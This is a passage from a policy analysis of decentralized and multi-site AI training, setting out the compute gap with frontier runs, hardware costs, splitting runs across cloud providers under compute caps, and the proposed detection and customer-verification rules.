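The two lines would meet in 2031, at about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. A run of that size would occupy around 600 million H100-equivalents for 100 days, about 30 times all the AI chips sold through 2025. Frontier runs might not reach that size by 2031 either. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated in 2024 that three-month runs above 2 × 10^28 FLOP would be inefficient, because chips would spend too long waiting for data. Faster growth in batch sizes could raise that limit to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

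### How much hardware could a network gather?

Epoch AI doubted that the 20-fold growth could last, and looked for precedents. The largest volunteer computing project so far is Folding@home, whose participants lend their computers to simulate proteins. It peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second. At that speed, a network could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 and twice the EU threshold. But protein simulations divide into small jobs that one home computer can finish alone. Training a large model requires far more memory and regular communication between machines, so many of the volunteers' computers would have been of little use for it. Home computers have become faster since Folding@home's peak in 2020, though.

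Bitcoin is a larger precedent. Epoch AI values the network's mining equipment and sites at about $30 billion, enough to build a one-gigawatt AI data center that could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The comparison is only financial, because mining chips cannot train AI models. Bitcoin attracted that investment by paying miners automatically in a currency they could sell. Covenant also pays participants in cryptocurrency, but it has attracted a tiny fraction of the investment, and nobody has shown that decentralized training can earn enough to pay for hardware on Bitcoin's scale.

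The third reference case is the world's stock of AI chips. In December 2025, Epoch AI put it at 15.7 million H100-equivalents, of which the largest data center held less than 2 percent. A later Epoch AI count puts sales through 2025 at 20.2 million. The five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which left many chips for work other than frontier AI. Most chips still weren't available to volunteers, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the total, and a network that wants their chips has to rent them at the market price. It is unclear how many of the rest sit idle, or for how long. Covenant's 20 participants, with the minimum hardware, had about 0.002 percent of the stock.

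Epoch AI concludes from Folding@home and Bitcoin that networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger and, with longer runs, train models with 50 to 5,000 times more compute. The lower end fits the slower estimate of Templar's speed: Folding@home's peak was 35 times that estimate (7 × 10^16) but less than three times the faster one (9 × 10^17). Epoch AI adds that the rapid growth could therefore continue for three to six years, which looks like a mistake. At 20-fold growth a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. Those increases would take three to six years at 4-fold a year, the rate at which the gap closes.

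If these precedents hold, the growth would stop well before decentralized training caught up. Even a network as rich as Bitcoin would fall short of the 2031 meeting point by a factor of 1,000.

### The gap in late 2026

Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in September 2026, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a higher New York Times estimate of nearly 10^27 calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. The two figures are consistent, since 100,000 chips of that generation would perform 10^27 operations in about 77 days with 8-bit numbers and 30 percent utilization.

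Covenant-72B still appears to be the largest decentralized run. GPT-6 Astra used about 2,100 times as much compute, so the gap has grown slightly over a year in which the trend would have cut it to a quarter of its size. Twenty-fold growth from Consilience would have produced a run of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP by now. Large decentralized runs are rare, and one new project could bring growth back to the trend, but for now the projected catch-up is still five and a half years away.

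The gap is narrower when Covenant is compared with a typical frontier model. Anthropic stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. That limit is about 200 times Covenant's compute. The statement allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, guesses that the larger Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

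The table shows what a network would need to reach each legal threshold in 100 days if every server worked as fast as Covenant's did. The costs assume about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, including the building. This is based on Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, which estimates that SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis cost $35.8 billion for 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

| Training compute | Multiple of Covenant-72B | Servers with eight B200s | Cost to build |
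|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (treaty draft's ban) | 2 | 29 | $17 million |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) | 21 | 290 | $170 million |
| 10^26 FLOP (California, New York) | 210 | 2,900 | $1.7 billion |
| 10^27 FLOP (GPT-6 Astra) | 2,100 | 29,000 | $17 billion |

These figures leave out the replica penalty, which would make the lower rows more expensive for a model of a given quality. If decentralized runs had grown 20-fold a year from March 2026, they would have passed 10^24 FLOP in June, and would pass 10^25 in March 2027 and 10^26 at the end of that year. June seems to have passed without such a run. If decentralized runs grew 5-fold a year, as frontier runs do, they would not reach the EU threshold until early 2028 or the American ones until mid-2029.

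### Hardware explains most of the gap

GPT-6 Astra's 2,100-fold lead over Covenant-72B in training compute comes mainly from the number of chips. About 17 of Covenant's servers, with some 135 chips in total, contributed to each round, compared with OpenAI's 100,000 chips, or 740 times as many. The remaining factor of 2.8 comes from differences in how much computing each chip did, which depends on things such as its speed, its utilization and the length of the run.

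The replica penalty widens the gap in quality, but even the twofold penalty measured with 16 replicas of a small model is minor compared with the 740-fold gap in scale.

Bandwidth has not been the limit either. Epoch AI estimated how far INTELLECT-1's network could have gone with existing methods. Sending 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, and only a quarter of the entries, would make each update eight times smaller, so the same links could support a model eight times larger. Under the Chinchilla law, compute grows with the square of model size, so the run would use 64 times as much compute. Continuing to train during the exchanges would allow the model to double in size again, which would quadruple the compute. Together, these changes would have raised INTELLECT-1's compute from 6 × 10^22 FLOP to about 1.5 × 10^25, some 30 times more than Covenant used. The estimate ignores the cost of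 sending the positions of the selected entries, and nobody has tested the full combination at that size. Still, it suggests that existing methods could handle far more hardware than any network has assembled.

The organizations that own enough chips have little reason to lend them. Epoch AI points out that frontier companies can afford data centers that train more efficiently, which leaves decentralized training to small companies. A better algorithm wouldn't change that, but a new source of money might. The protection this gives a regulator depends heavily on the compute threshold. Few groups could assemble $1.7 billion of hardware for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but many could assemble $17 million of hardware for a run of 10^24 FLOP. Algorithms would become a serious obstacle again if a network reached thousands of replicas, where the penalty is unmeasured.

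### The gap in capability

Epoch AI estimated that INTELLECT-1 scores around 98 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The three leading models listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for September scored between 162 and 166. The 76-point difference between INTELLECT-1 and Claude Fable 5.2 is approximate because Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index that month. INTELLECT-1 is also from 2024, and Covenant-72B is clearly better.

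The gap can also be measured in years. Covenant-72B, the best decentralized model, performs about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in July 2023, four months after the stronger GPT-4. That puts it at least three years behind the frontier in ability. In compute it is nearly six years behind, since OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. Much of the difference between these two gaps comes from published improvements in data and training methods, which decentralized projects can also use.

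Better methods also reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model. Anthropic's figures worry backslashN because several proposed agreements assume that frontier models will need clusters too big to hide. Nesov replies that the risk depends on when the dangerous abilities appear. He guesses that recent advances cut the compute for a given level of ability to a third, so a model as good as Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 FLOP. That is 200 times what Covenant used, and a decentralized project would also have to discover Anthropic's unpublished methods for itself. Anthropic has released little that would settle the question. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports the company's pretraining loss over time, but that measure leaves out gains from reinforcement learning.

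A group that only wants a capable model doesn't have to pretrain one. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best model with downloadable weights, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity. Prime Intellect and Nous have already done further training across many sites, and a group that did the same with such a model would start months behind the frontier rather than years. A threshold on pretraining compute wouldn't restrict this, but the treaty draft's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training would, at least in principle.

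### Ten gigawatts over 23 sites

The companies interested in multi-site training own or rent most of the world's chips, so they have enough hardware for it. Epoch AI estimates that Google used between 5 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings. Clusters that join several campuses are uncommon, and companies have demonstrated them only below frontier scale.

Epoch AI designed a much larger hypothetical run to find out whether distance would prevent it. It selected 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and imagined a data center beside each. Together, the data centers would draw 10 gigawatts and hold 3.7 million Nvidia GPUs. At 30 percent utilization, the GPUs would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, about 50 times the training compute of GPT-6 Astra.

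The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token, and it trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run takes 1.8 million steps, so each step can last about 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allowed a quarter of a second per step for the sites to exchange gradients, which would lengthen the run by at most 5 percent.

The sites form a ring with 4,800 kilometers of fiber. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to go all the way around. The gradient is a bigger problem: at 16 bits per parameter it comes to 1.15 million gigabits, and sending it in 0.19 seconds requires links of 6 million gigabits per second. That is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. It is nevertheless affordable:

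| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Laying 4,800 km of fiber | $290 million |
| Optical switches at 23 sites | $120 million |
| Building the data centers | $90 billion |
| Server racks | $150 billion |

The network adds less than 0.2 percent to the total. The design uses ordinary data parallelism, so it has no replica penalty. DiLoCo with 4-bit updates every 100 steps would reduce the links to about 12,000 gigabits per second, which a single existing cable could carry. But this would save at most $410 million, and wasting 1 percent of the chips' work would cost the equivalent of $2.4 billion. Low-communication training is therefore not worth using at this scale for a company that can lay its own fiber.

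The design shows that the network is feasible, but its other assumptions are less convincing. Epoch AI doubts that these power plants would be available, and its cost estimate excludes the work of getting permits in many states. The batch size is also an extrapolation, 17 times larger than DeepSeek-V3's. Smaller batches would shorten each step and therefore require faster links.

### Why companies build single sites first

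A single campus is easier to run than several distant sites. Long-distance links can fail, and engineers have to coordinate work and save copies of the model across all the sites. Each site also has its own regulators and supply of skilled labor. A single campus can also use training methods that don't work over long distances, including any future ones that need constant communication.

The main argument for splitting a training run across sites is that several smaller loads in different regions are easier to supply with electricity than one large load. In the United States, requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process, and utilities hesitate to build for a single very large customer that might go bankrupt. Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can get power for, and to prefer scattered clusters only above about 10 gigawatts.

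Split runs are still far from frontier scale. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November, with about 1 gigawatt. If training runs keep growing at their recent pace, the largest could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents by late 2027. Two campuses already under development, QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta Hyperion, should each have at least 3.5 million by the start of 2028. Delays could change this. So could an end to the trend toward longer runs, because developers might then need to spread training across more clusters.

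Some companies could gain from linking sites sooner. Epoch AI estimates that Google's four data centers around Omaha and Lincoln had about 510,000 H100-equivalents in total by mid-2026, and that the largest had 160,000. Microsoft plans to connect its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which together would have slightly more compute than Colossus 2.

Splitting a run in these ways would do little to hide it. Even the smallest site in the 10-gigawatt design would hold about 110,000 GPUs, which Scher and colleagues consider easy to find. That site would perform 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, well over every threshold now in law. Dividing the same run among 1,000 sites would reduce each site's share to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI sees little benefit in sites that small, "except perhaps for concealing them".

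## Dividing a run among several cloud providers

A developer that rents its chips can divide a run without building any sites of its own. It buys part of the compute from each of several cloud providers, whose data centers may be large and well known. If a per-provider cap limits what each company may supply, the largest run that fits under it is about

largest run ≈ number of providers × cap ÷ penalty for splitting

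The penalty is the factor by which splitting raises the compute needed for an equally good model, so the result is quality-adjusted compute.

### How large a run fits under a cap

The table assumes eight providers and a penalty of 1.5, which is probably somewhat high for a large model.

| Cap per provider | Total from eight providers | Quality-adjusted compute | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 8 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 | Half the EU threshold |
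| 10^25 FLOP | 8 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | A tenth of Grok 4 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | Equal to Grok 4, half of GPT-6 Astra |

A cap of 10^26 FLOP would allow a run close to the frontier. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would limit a developer to about a twentieth of GPT-6 Astra's compute, and to a tenth of the 10^26 FLOP that Anthropic gives as the upper limit for most of its 2026 models.

Each additional provider helps less than the one before, because the penalty grows with the number of replicas. A developer needs 18 providers to reach ten times the cap if every eightfold increase in replicas multiplies the penalty by 1.5, or 14 if the factor is 1.25, as in Google's tests at 2.4 billion parameters.

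*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) uses similar arithmetic. It proposes a threshold slightly above the compute of current models. A new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much compute as the last, so a developer would need more than ten providers to train one without crossing the threshold at any of them. It would be hard to find that many providers with enough spare chips, especially without being noticed.

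This reasoning holds for a developer that wants to overtake the frontier. It works less well for one that wants to reach a fixed level of ability, because better methods keep lowering the compute required. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) cites estimates that the compute required falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a model that takes 18 providers to train today would take six in a year and two in two years, unless the regulator lowered the cap.

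To prevent runs above a certain size, a regulator would have to set the cap at each provider to that size divided by the number of providers a developer might plausibly use. With ten providers, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would require a cap of 10^25, which 1,300 H100s reach in 90 days. The treaty draft's ban at 10^24 FLOP would require a cap of 10^23, which only 13 H100s, or less than two servers, reach in the same time. A cap that low would affect a great many ordinary customers, and far more than ten companies can supply two servers. Per-provider caps are therefore much better suited to frontier-scale runs than to small ones.

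### In sequence or in parallel

The regulator should also leave the penalty out of its calculation, because a developer can avoid it by running the pieces in sequence. The developer trains the model at one provider until close to the cap, then copies it to a second provider and continues there. Only one replica exists at any time, so the developer can use ordinary training methods and loses no quality. Seferis and Fist call this the most straightforward and economically feasible form of compute structuring.

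Moving the model is easy. The best model size for a training run of 10^26 FLOP is about 910 billion parameters. The parameters and AdamW's two running averages take 12 bytes per parameter, or about 11 terabytes. A 10 Gbps connection can transfer that in about two and a half hours.

In parallel splitting, all the providers train at once and exchange updates, which is practical only with low-communication training. The table compares parallel and sequential splitting for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP that uses ten providers, each capped at 10^25 FLOP. It leaves out the extra compute that the parallel version would need to match the sequential one.

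| | In sequence | In parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at each provider | 13,000 H100s | 1,300 H100s |
| Time at each provider | 9 days | 90 days |
| Data sent between providers | 11 terabytes at each of nine moves | Updates throughout the run |
| New training method | No | Yes |
| Replica penalty | None | About 1.3 to 1.6 |

The sequential developer is easier to detect because it needs a much larger cluster at each provider. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers measure a customer's computing speed as well as its total computation. A customer with 13,000 H100s may leave after nine days, well before it reaches 10^26 FLOP, but the provider can tell from the first day that the cluster is fast enough to reach that total in 90 days. The developer could rent fewer chips at a time, but the run would take proportionally longer.

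The parallel developer's individual clusters are less conspicuous, but its jobs last longer and must keep communicating with computers outside the provider's network.

### What a provider can observe

Cloud providers do not normally inspect their customers' code or data, and their contracts generally forbid it. They still collect a good deal of other information to send bills and keep their machines working. Heim and colleagues reviewed providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They sorted the information as follows:

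| Information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, internet addresses | Yes, but customers can falsify much of it | Identifying the customer |
| Billing | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, and customers can hardly alter it | Estimating compute |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Estimating compute, recognizing training |
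| Individual machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do | Estimating compute, recognizing training |
| Job contents | Code, data, training settings | No | Checking exactly what the customer did |

Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, and sometimes charge for it. These measurements can show whether machines outside the cluster took part in a job.

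Compute estimates from billing records depend heavily on the assumed chip speed and utilization. Heim and colleagues calculated that a run of 10^26 FLOP would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilization. With 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilization, 13,000 would be enough. A provider that wants an upper limit on the compute used should assume the higher speed and utilization, and it can narrow the range by measuring how busy the chips are.

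A cloud provider can add up the compute used by all of a customer's jobs, even without knowing what the customer is running. No single run by that customer on the provider's machines can have used more than this total. The provider can count jobs across all its data centers, so a developer gains nothing by dividing a run among several of them.

Recognizing a training run is harder than counting compute. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to run tens of thousands of chips at a steady rate, produce regular traffic between machines and exchange little data with outside systems. They cite a study in which software identified AI jobs of ten types with 95 percent accuracy. The researchers had run most of those jobs themselves on a narrow range of hardware, so accuracy in a commercial data center could be lower. Even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each error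 means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

A split run also lacks one of the signs in that description, little outside traffic, because it has to exchange updates with other sites. A provider that dismissed any job with heavy outside traffic would miss a split run.

### The detection method of Seferis and Fist

Seferis and Fist turn these observations into a five-step procedure. Providers verify their customers and report large jobs to a central body, which could identify customers by codes instead of names.

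1. **Classify each job.** The provider asks the customer what the job is for and accepts the answer if it is "training". Otherwise it checks the job's total compute, its speed in operations per second and the bandwidth between its machines. A job that exceeds the thresholds for all three counts as training. A job that exceeds one or two counts as potentially training.
2. **Link the jobs by customer.** The procedure collects every job from one customer that may be training, including jobs at other providers.
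3. **Add up jobs that run one after another.** If their combined compute or average speed exceeds a threshold, someone inspects the customer.
4. **Add up jobs that run at the same time and exchange data.** The procedure treats them as one run if the traffic between them exceeds a set amount, and then applies the same thresholds.
5. **Combine the two.** A final check covers runs that are partly sequential and partly parallel.

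Seferis and Fist deliberately set the compute threshold in the first step low. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, they suggest looking at every job above 10^24 FLOP, so that the calculation includes pieces a hundred times smaller than the legal threshold. They set the bandwidth threshold at the level of the best connections between AI chips, so an even smaller job could count as potential training if it ran on a well-connected cluster.

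The speed threshold adds a separate safeguard. Seferis and Fist want to make an unreported frontier run take at least three years, not to make it impossible. By then the rest of the field will have moved on, and they assume that developers will not accept a run longer than about 18 months. Spreading 10^26 FLOP over three years gives 1.1 × 10^18 operations per second, the output of about 1,100 H100s at the speed assumed above.

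For short runs, this threshold works without any cooperation between providers. If a developer divides a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP equally among as many as 12 providers, each piece is still fast enough to exceed the threshold. Over 18 months, the same run is six times slower, so dividing it equally among three providers brings every piece below the threshold, and detecting the run then depends on adding up the pieces.

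Such a low threshold would cause false alarms. Many companies probably rent 1,100 H100s to run finished models for their users, and the AI chips sold through 2025 would be enough for about 18,000 customers of that size. The real number must be far smaller, since a few companies hold most of the chips, but inspectors could still have many to check. Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections because they expect only a handful of companies to work at frontier scale. If the legal threshold were 10^25 FLOP, the equivalent speed would be 110 H100s, and their reasoning would no longer be convincing.

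Customers may also disguise their jobs, as Kryś and colleagues expect. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy overall, but with only 43 to 87 percent accuracy on the hardest disguised cases.

### How much traffic a split run would produce

The fourth step depends on noticing the data that parallel jobs exchange. Seferis and Fist argue that this traffic would reveal a large run even if low-communication training reduced it a thousandfold. The model would be so big that the remaining traffic would still be large, and the exchanges would come at regular intervals.

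The experiments behind this argument are old and used DiLoCo on models with up to about a billion parameters. The largest setup had four servers with eight H100s each. Seferis and Fist were unsure whether the method would work at larger sizes. Decentralized runs are still far below frontier scale, but after Covenant-72B and Google's tests with eight replicas, a regulator can no longer assume that low-communication training works only for small models.

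The newer methods also send less data. Training the 910-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens over 90 days, with batches of 63 million tokens as for DeepSeek-V3, would take about 289,000 steps of 27 seconds each. The table shows how much data a provider holding one replica would send. The sizes of the sparse updates are scaled up from Covenant-72B, which sent about 2 gigabytes for 72 billion parameters.

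| Method | Size of one update | Time between exchanges | Total sent | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism, 16-bit | 1,820 GB | 27 seconds | 526,000 TB | 540 Gbps |
| DiLoCo, 4-bit, every 100 steps | 455 GB | 45 minutes | 1,300 TB | 1.4 Gbps |
| DiLoCo, 4-bit, every 500 steps | 455 GB | 3.7 hours | 260 TB | 0.27 Gbps |
| Sparse updates, every 30 steps | 25 GB | 13 minutes | 240 TB | 0.25 Gbps |
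| Sparse updates, every 500 steps | 25 GB | 3.7 hours | 15 TB | 0.015 Gbps |

Nobody has tried these methods on a model this large, and the last row combines long rounds with heavy compression, which could damage quality. The other low-communication rows are closer to what developers have done with smaller models. In those rows, a provider would send hundreds of terabytes or more over three months, and its meters would record this traffic.

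Whether the procedure would flag that traffic depends on the threshold. Seferis and Fist suggest setting it by multiplying the model's size by the number of updates, then reducing the result by "few orders of magnitude". In this example, reducing it by three orders of magnitude gives a threshold of about 530 terabytes, and DiLoCo with 100-step rounds is the only low-communication method that exceeds it. Reducing it by four gives 53 terabytes, and every row except the last exceeds that.

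Lowering the threshold further could flag ordinary customers, who load data and save copies of their models elsewhere. Seferis and Fist suggest treating any outside traffic from a training job as suspicious, because a normal run should have none. But one full copy of this model's training state takes 11 terabytes, nearly as much as the last row's total for the whole run. At that level, volume alone would not distinguish a split run from a customer that keeps backups.

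Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail in one case, when the pieces of a run hardly need to communicate. Their example is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many specialized parts, called experts. Researchers have trained experts separately and then merged them with a short period of further training, but only at small scale, and frontier developers train all the experts together. If separate training worked for large models, the pieces would exchange almost nothing until they had finished, and Seferis and Fist think regulators might then have to rely on checks built into the chips.

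### Adding up the pieces

Traffic matters less if a regulator can add up everything that one customer buys. The total across all providers is an upper limit on the size of any single run, just as it is within one provider. Adding jobs together whether or not they communicate would produce more false alarms, since a large company may run many unrelated projects. But it would cover the mixture-of-experts case and the low-traffic methods in the table. Splitting a run among providers also wouldn't help a customer avoid a cap on the combined total.

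This approach requires reliable identities and shared records, and Seferis and Fist assume both. They also assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can run frontier training. The method doesn't depend much on the exact number, but a small group would find it easier to agree on a reporting system.

The evidence on that assumption is mixed. According to *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (Ramzanali, 2025), three companies control two-thirds of the general cloud market. For generative AI, however, Copenhagen Economics (2025) found many providers of compute, including several new ones whose revenue was more than doubling. The assumption also concerns the wrong companies, because a provider that hosts a tenth of a frontier run doesn't have to be able to host all of it. Many smaller firms could supply 1,300 H100s. By Epoch AI's figures, almost 6 million H100-equivalents were held outside the five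 companies with most of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. A reporting system limited to the ten largest providers would leave out much of the capacity that a split run could use.

A more serious weakness is that the procedure, which examines one customer at a time, can add up jobs only if it knows that they belong to the same organization. Seferis and Fist point out that providers already record names, payment details and internet addresses. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can falsify much of this information, and recommend the deeper checks that banks make on high-risk clients, including finding out who ultimately owns the company. Such checks are expensive, but few customers buy compute at frontier scale.

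Even perfect identification would not link customers that are separate. If the 30 contributors to INTELLECT-1 had each rented their servers, they would have counted as 30 unrelated customers under the procedure. To detect a decentralized run, the procedure would have to link different customers' jobs by their traffic, which Seferis and Fist's version does not do.

The shared records do not yet exist. Kryś and colleagues think that monitoring how much data a cluster sends and receives, and which internet addresses it contacts, might reveal a parallel split, but that this will be difficult unless providers share information. In 2025 they judged that work on customer checks and monitoring was too slow to keep up with the risk. They refer readers to Seferis and Fist for ways to detect structuring, so the two papers disagree more about how soon anyone will use the technique than about the technique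 itself.

Sharing records also has commercial and legal obstacles. Cloud companies compete, and a list of who is training what, and how much compute they are buying, is commercially sensitive. Exchanging this information may also break antitrust law. Egan and Heim therefore asked the US government to publish guidance on what providers may share. Seferis and Fist propose that a central body receive the reports, which would reduce the problem because the companies would not see each other's data.

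To add up the parts of a divided run, the body would also need reports on jobs well below the legal threshold. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* recommends monitoring these smaller jobs, partly to detect structuring. This extends the reporting burden to customers who will never come near the threshold.

National borders may be the hardest obstacle. A US agency can require reports from American providers, but a developer can rent from companies in several countries. Heim and colleagues note that the European Court of Justice has overturned two agreements on transferring personal data to the United States, so even close allies may struggle to pool customer records. They suggest that each government could collect reports on customers based in its own country and exchange some of the information. A developer could still rent the rest of its compute in a country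 that doesn't participate.

A final gap is training by companies that own their chips. Google is both a cloud provider and a frontier developer, so no independent company keeps records of its training. Heim and colleagues want internal use to count the same way as sales to customers, but they expect that regulators would need inspections or whistleblower schemes to check it.

### Customer checks in the United States

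The method requires verified customer identities, but US law does not yet require cloud providers to collect them. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the rule as not enacted. The Washington think tank CNAS wrote in *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (June 2026) that cloud providers have "no binding obligation to verify their customers". CNAS adds that providers probably know something about their largest customers, but it does not consider this a substitute for a formal system.

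Export controls have imposed narrower duties. The January 2026 Federal Register rule makes screening remote users a license condition for chip buyers in China and Macau. The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, then issued a broader rule on remote access, which took effect on November 19. BIS (2026) says the broader rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around restrictions on chip shipments by using data centers in third countries.

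A BIS interim final rule is the closest thing to a per-provider cap now in force. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a license.

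The rule limits computing speed rather than training compute, with a cap of 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit corresponds to roughly 760 H100s, which could perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days.

BIS partly anticipated splitting by also applying the limit to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. One company's connected sites would probably fit that description. It is less clear whether two competing providers' data centers would count as linked if a customer's jobs on them exchanged updates every few hours. The providers might not know about each other, and the license requirement depends on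 knowledge.

The rule gives providers a strong reason to find out where a customer's parent company is based. It does not cover an American or European developer that splits a run. It may also not apply to data centers inside the United States, since the law firm Wiley's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), refers to "certain foreign data center activities". US providers therefore appear to have no general duty to verify large customers. A company that the rule covers could still use eight data centers that did not count as linked, each just below the limit, and get about 5 × 10^25 FLOP from them in 90 days. After a penalty of 1.5, that equals an efficient run of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the EU threshold.

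## Spreading a run over small sites that the developer owns

A developer that owns its chips has no cloud provider to add up its compute or report it, but a regulator can still search for its buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellite images reliably reveal data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. How much this limit on detection matters depends on how good a model a developer could train across many smaller sites.

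The most detailed study of that question is a simulation from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers also wrote the treaty draft. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) models a well-funded developer that wants to stay under the draft's cluster limit. Each site has at most 16 H100-equivalents, the sites communicate over 100 Mbps internet connections, and the run lasts about two years. The simulation covers only pretraining, which Rahman considers the hardest phase to split across sites.

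### How the simulation works

The simulation starts with raw compute, the operations that the chips perform for training, and reduces it in two steps:

local-equivalent compute = raw compute × η

quality-adjusted compute = local-equivalent compute × χ

The efficiency factor η is the share of the work that remains useful after splitting. It is the product of four smaller factors, each at most 1:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

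- η_H is the penalty for long rounds between exchanges. Rahman sets it to 1 − α log₁₀(H), where H is the number of inner steps and α is about 0.05 for a model with 250 billion parameters. The loss is usually between 2 and 10 percent.
- η_comp is the penalty for compressing updates. Rahman sets it to 0.99 for updates compressed 150-fold, based on Covenant-72B.
- η_rep is the penalty for averaging replicas that have drifted apart. It ranges from 0.15 to 0.90 and causes most of the waste in most of the simulated runs.
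- η_act applies only when several sites share one replica and have to compress the activations they pass to each other.

The second step corrects for overtraining, which occurs because small sites can hold only small models. The factor χ converts the result into the compute that a model of the best size would need to reach the same quality.

In the simulated run that reaches 10^25 FLOP, η_H is about 0.93 and η_comp is 0.99. The total efficiency factor is 0.37, so η_rep is about 0.40. The chips perform 2.7 × 10^25 operations, which are as useful as 10^25 operations at a single site. The model is also too small for that much training, so χ is 0.63, and the run is worth 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP in quality-adjusted compute.

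### What the hardware would cost

Rahman searched for the cheapest hardware that would reach each target, counting a target as reached when local-equivalent compute passed it. The table shows five of the results. Raw compute is the target divided by η, or slightly more where the run overshoots the target.

| Target | Sites | Hardware cost | Raw compute | η | χ | Quality-adjusted compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
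| 10^24 FLOP (treaty draft's ban) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.6 × 10^24 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) | 34 | $31 million | 2.7 × 10^25 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-4) | 101 | $91 million | 8.1 × 10^25 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | $441 million | 2.5 × 10^26 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 FLOP (California) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.5 × 10^26 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

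At 10^25 FLOP, splitting the run costs about three times as much as using a single site. That ratio depends on internet bandwidth. With 1 Gbps links the hardware cost falls to $13 million, and with 10 Mbps links it rises to $2.8 billion. Message delay again makes little difference. These figures exclude electricity, premises and staff.

The threefold figure also leaves out model quality. With both factors included, the split run performs more than four times as many operations, 1 / (0.37 × 0.63), as an efficient single-site run would need for an equally good model.

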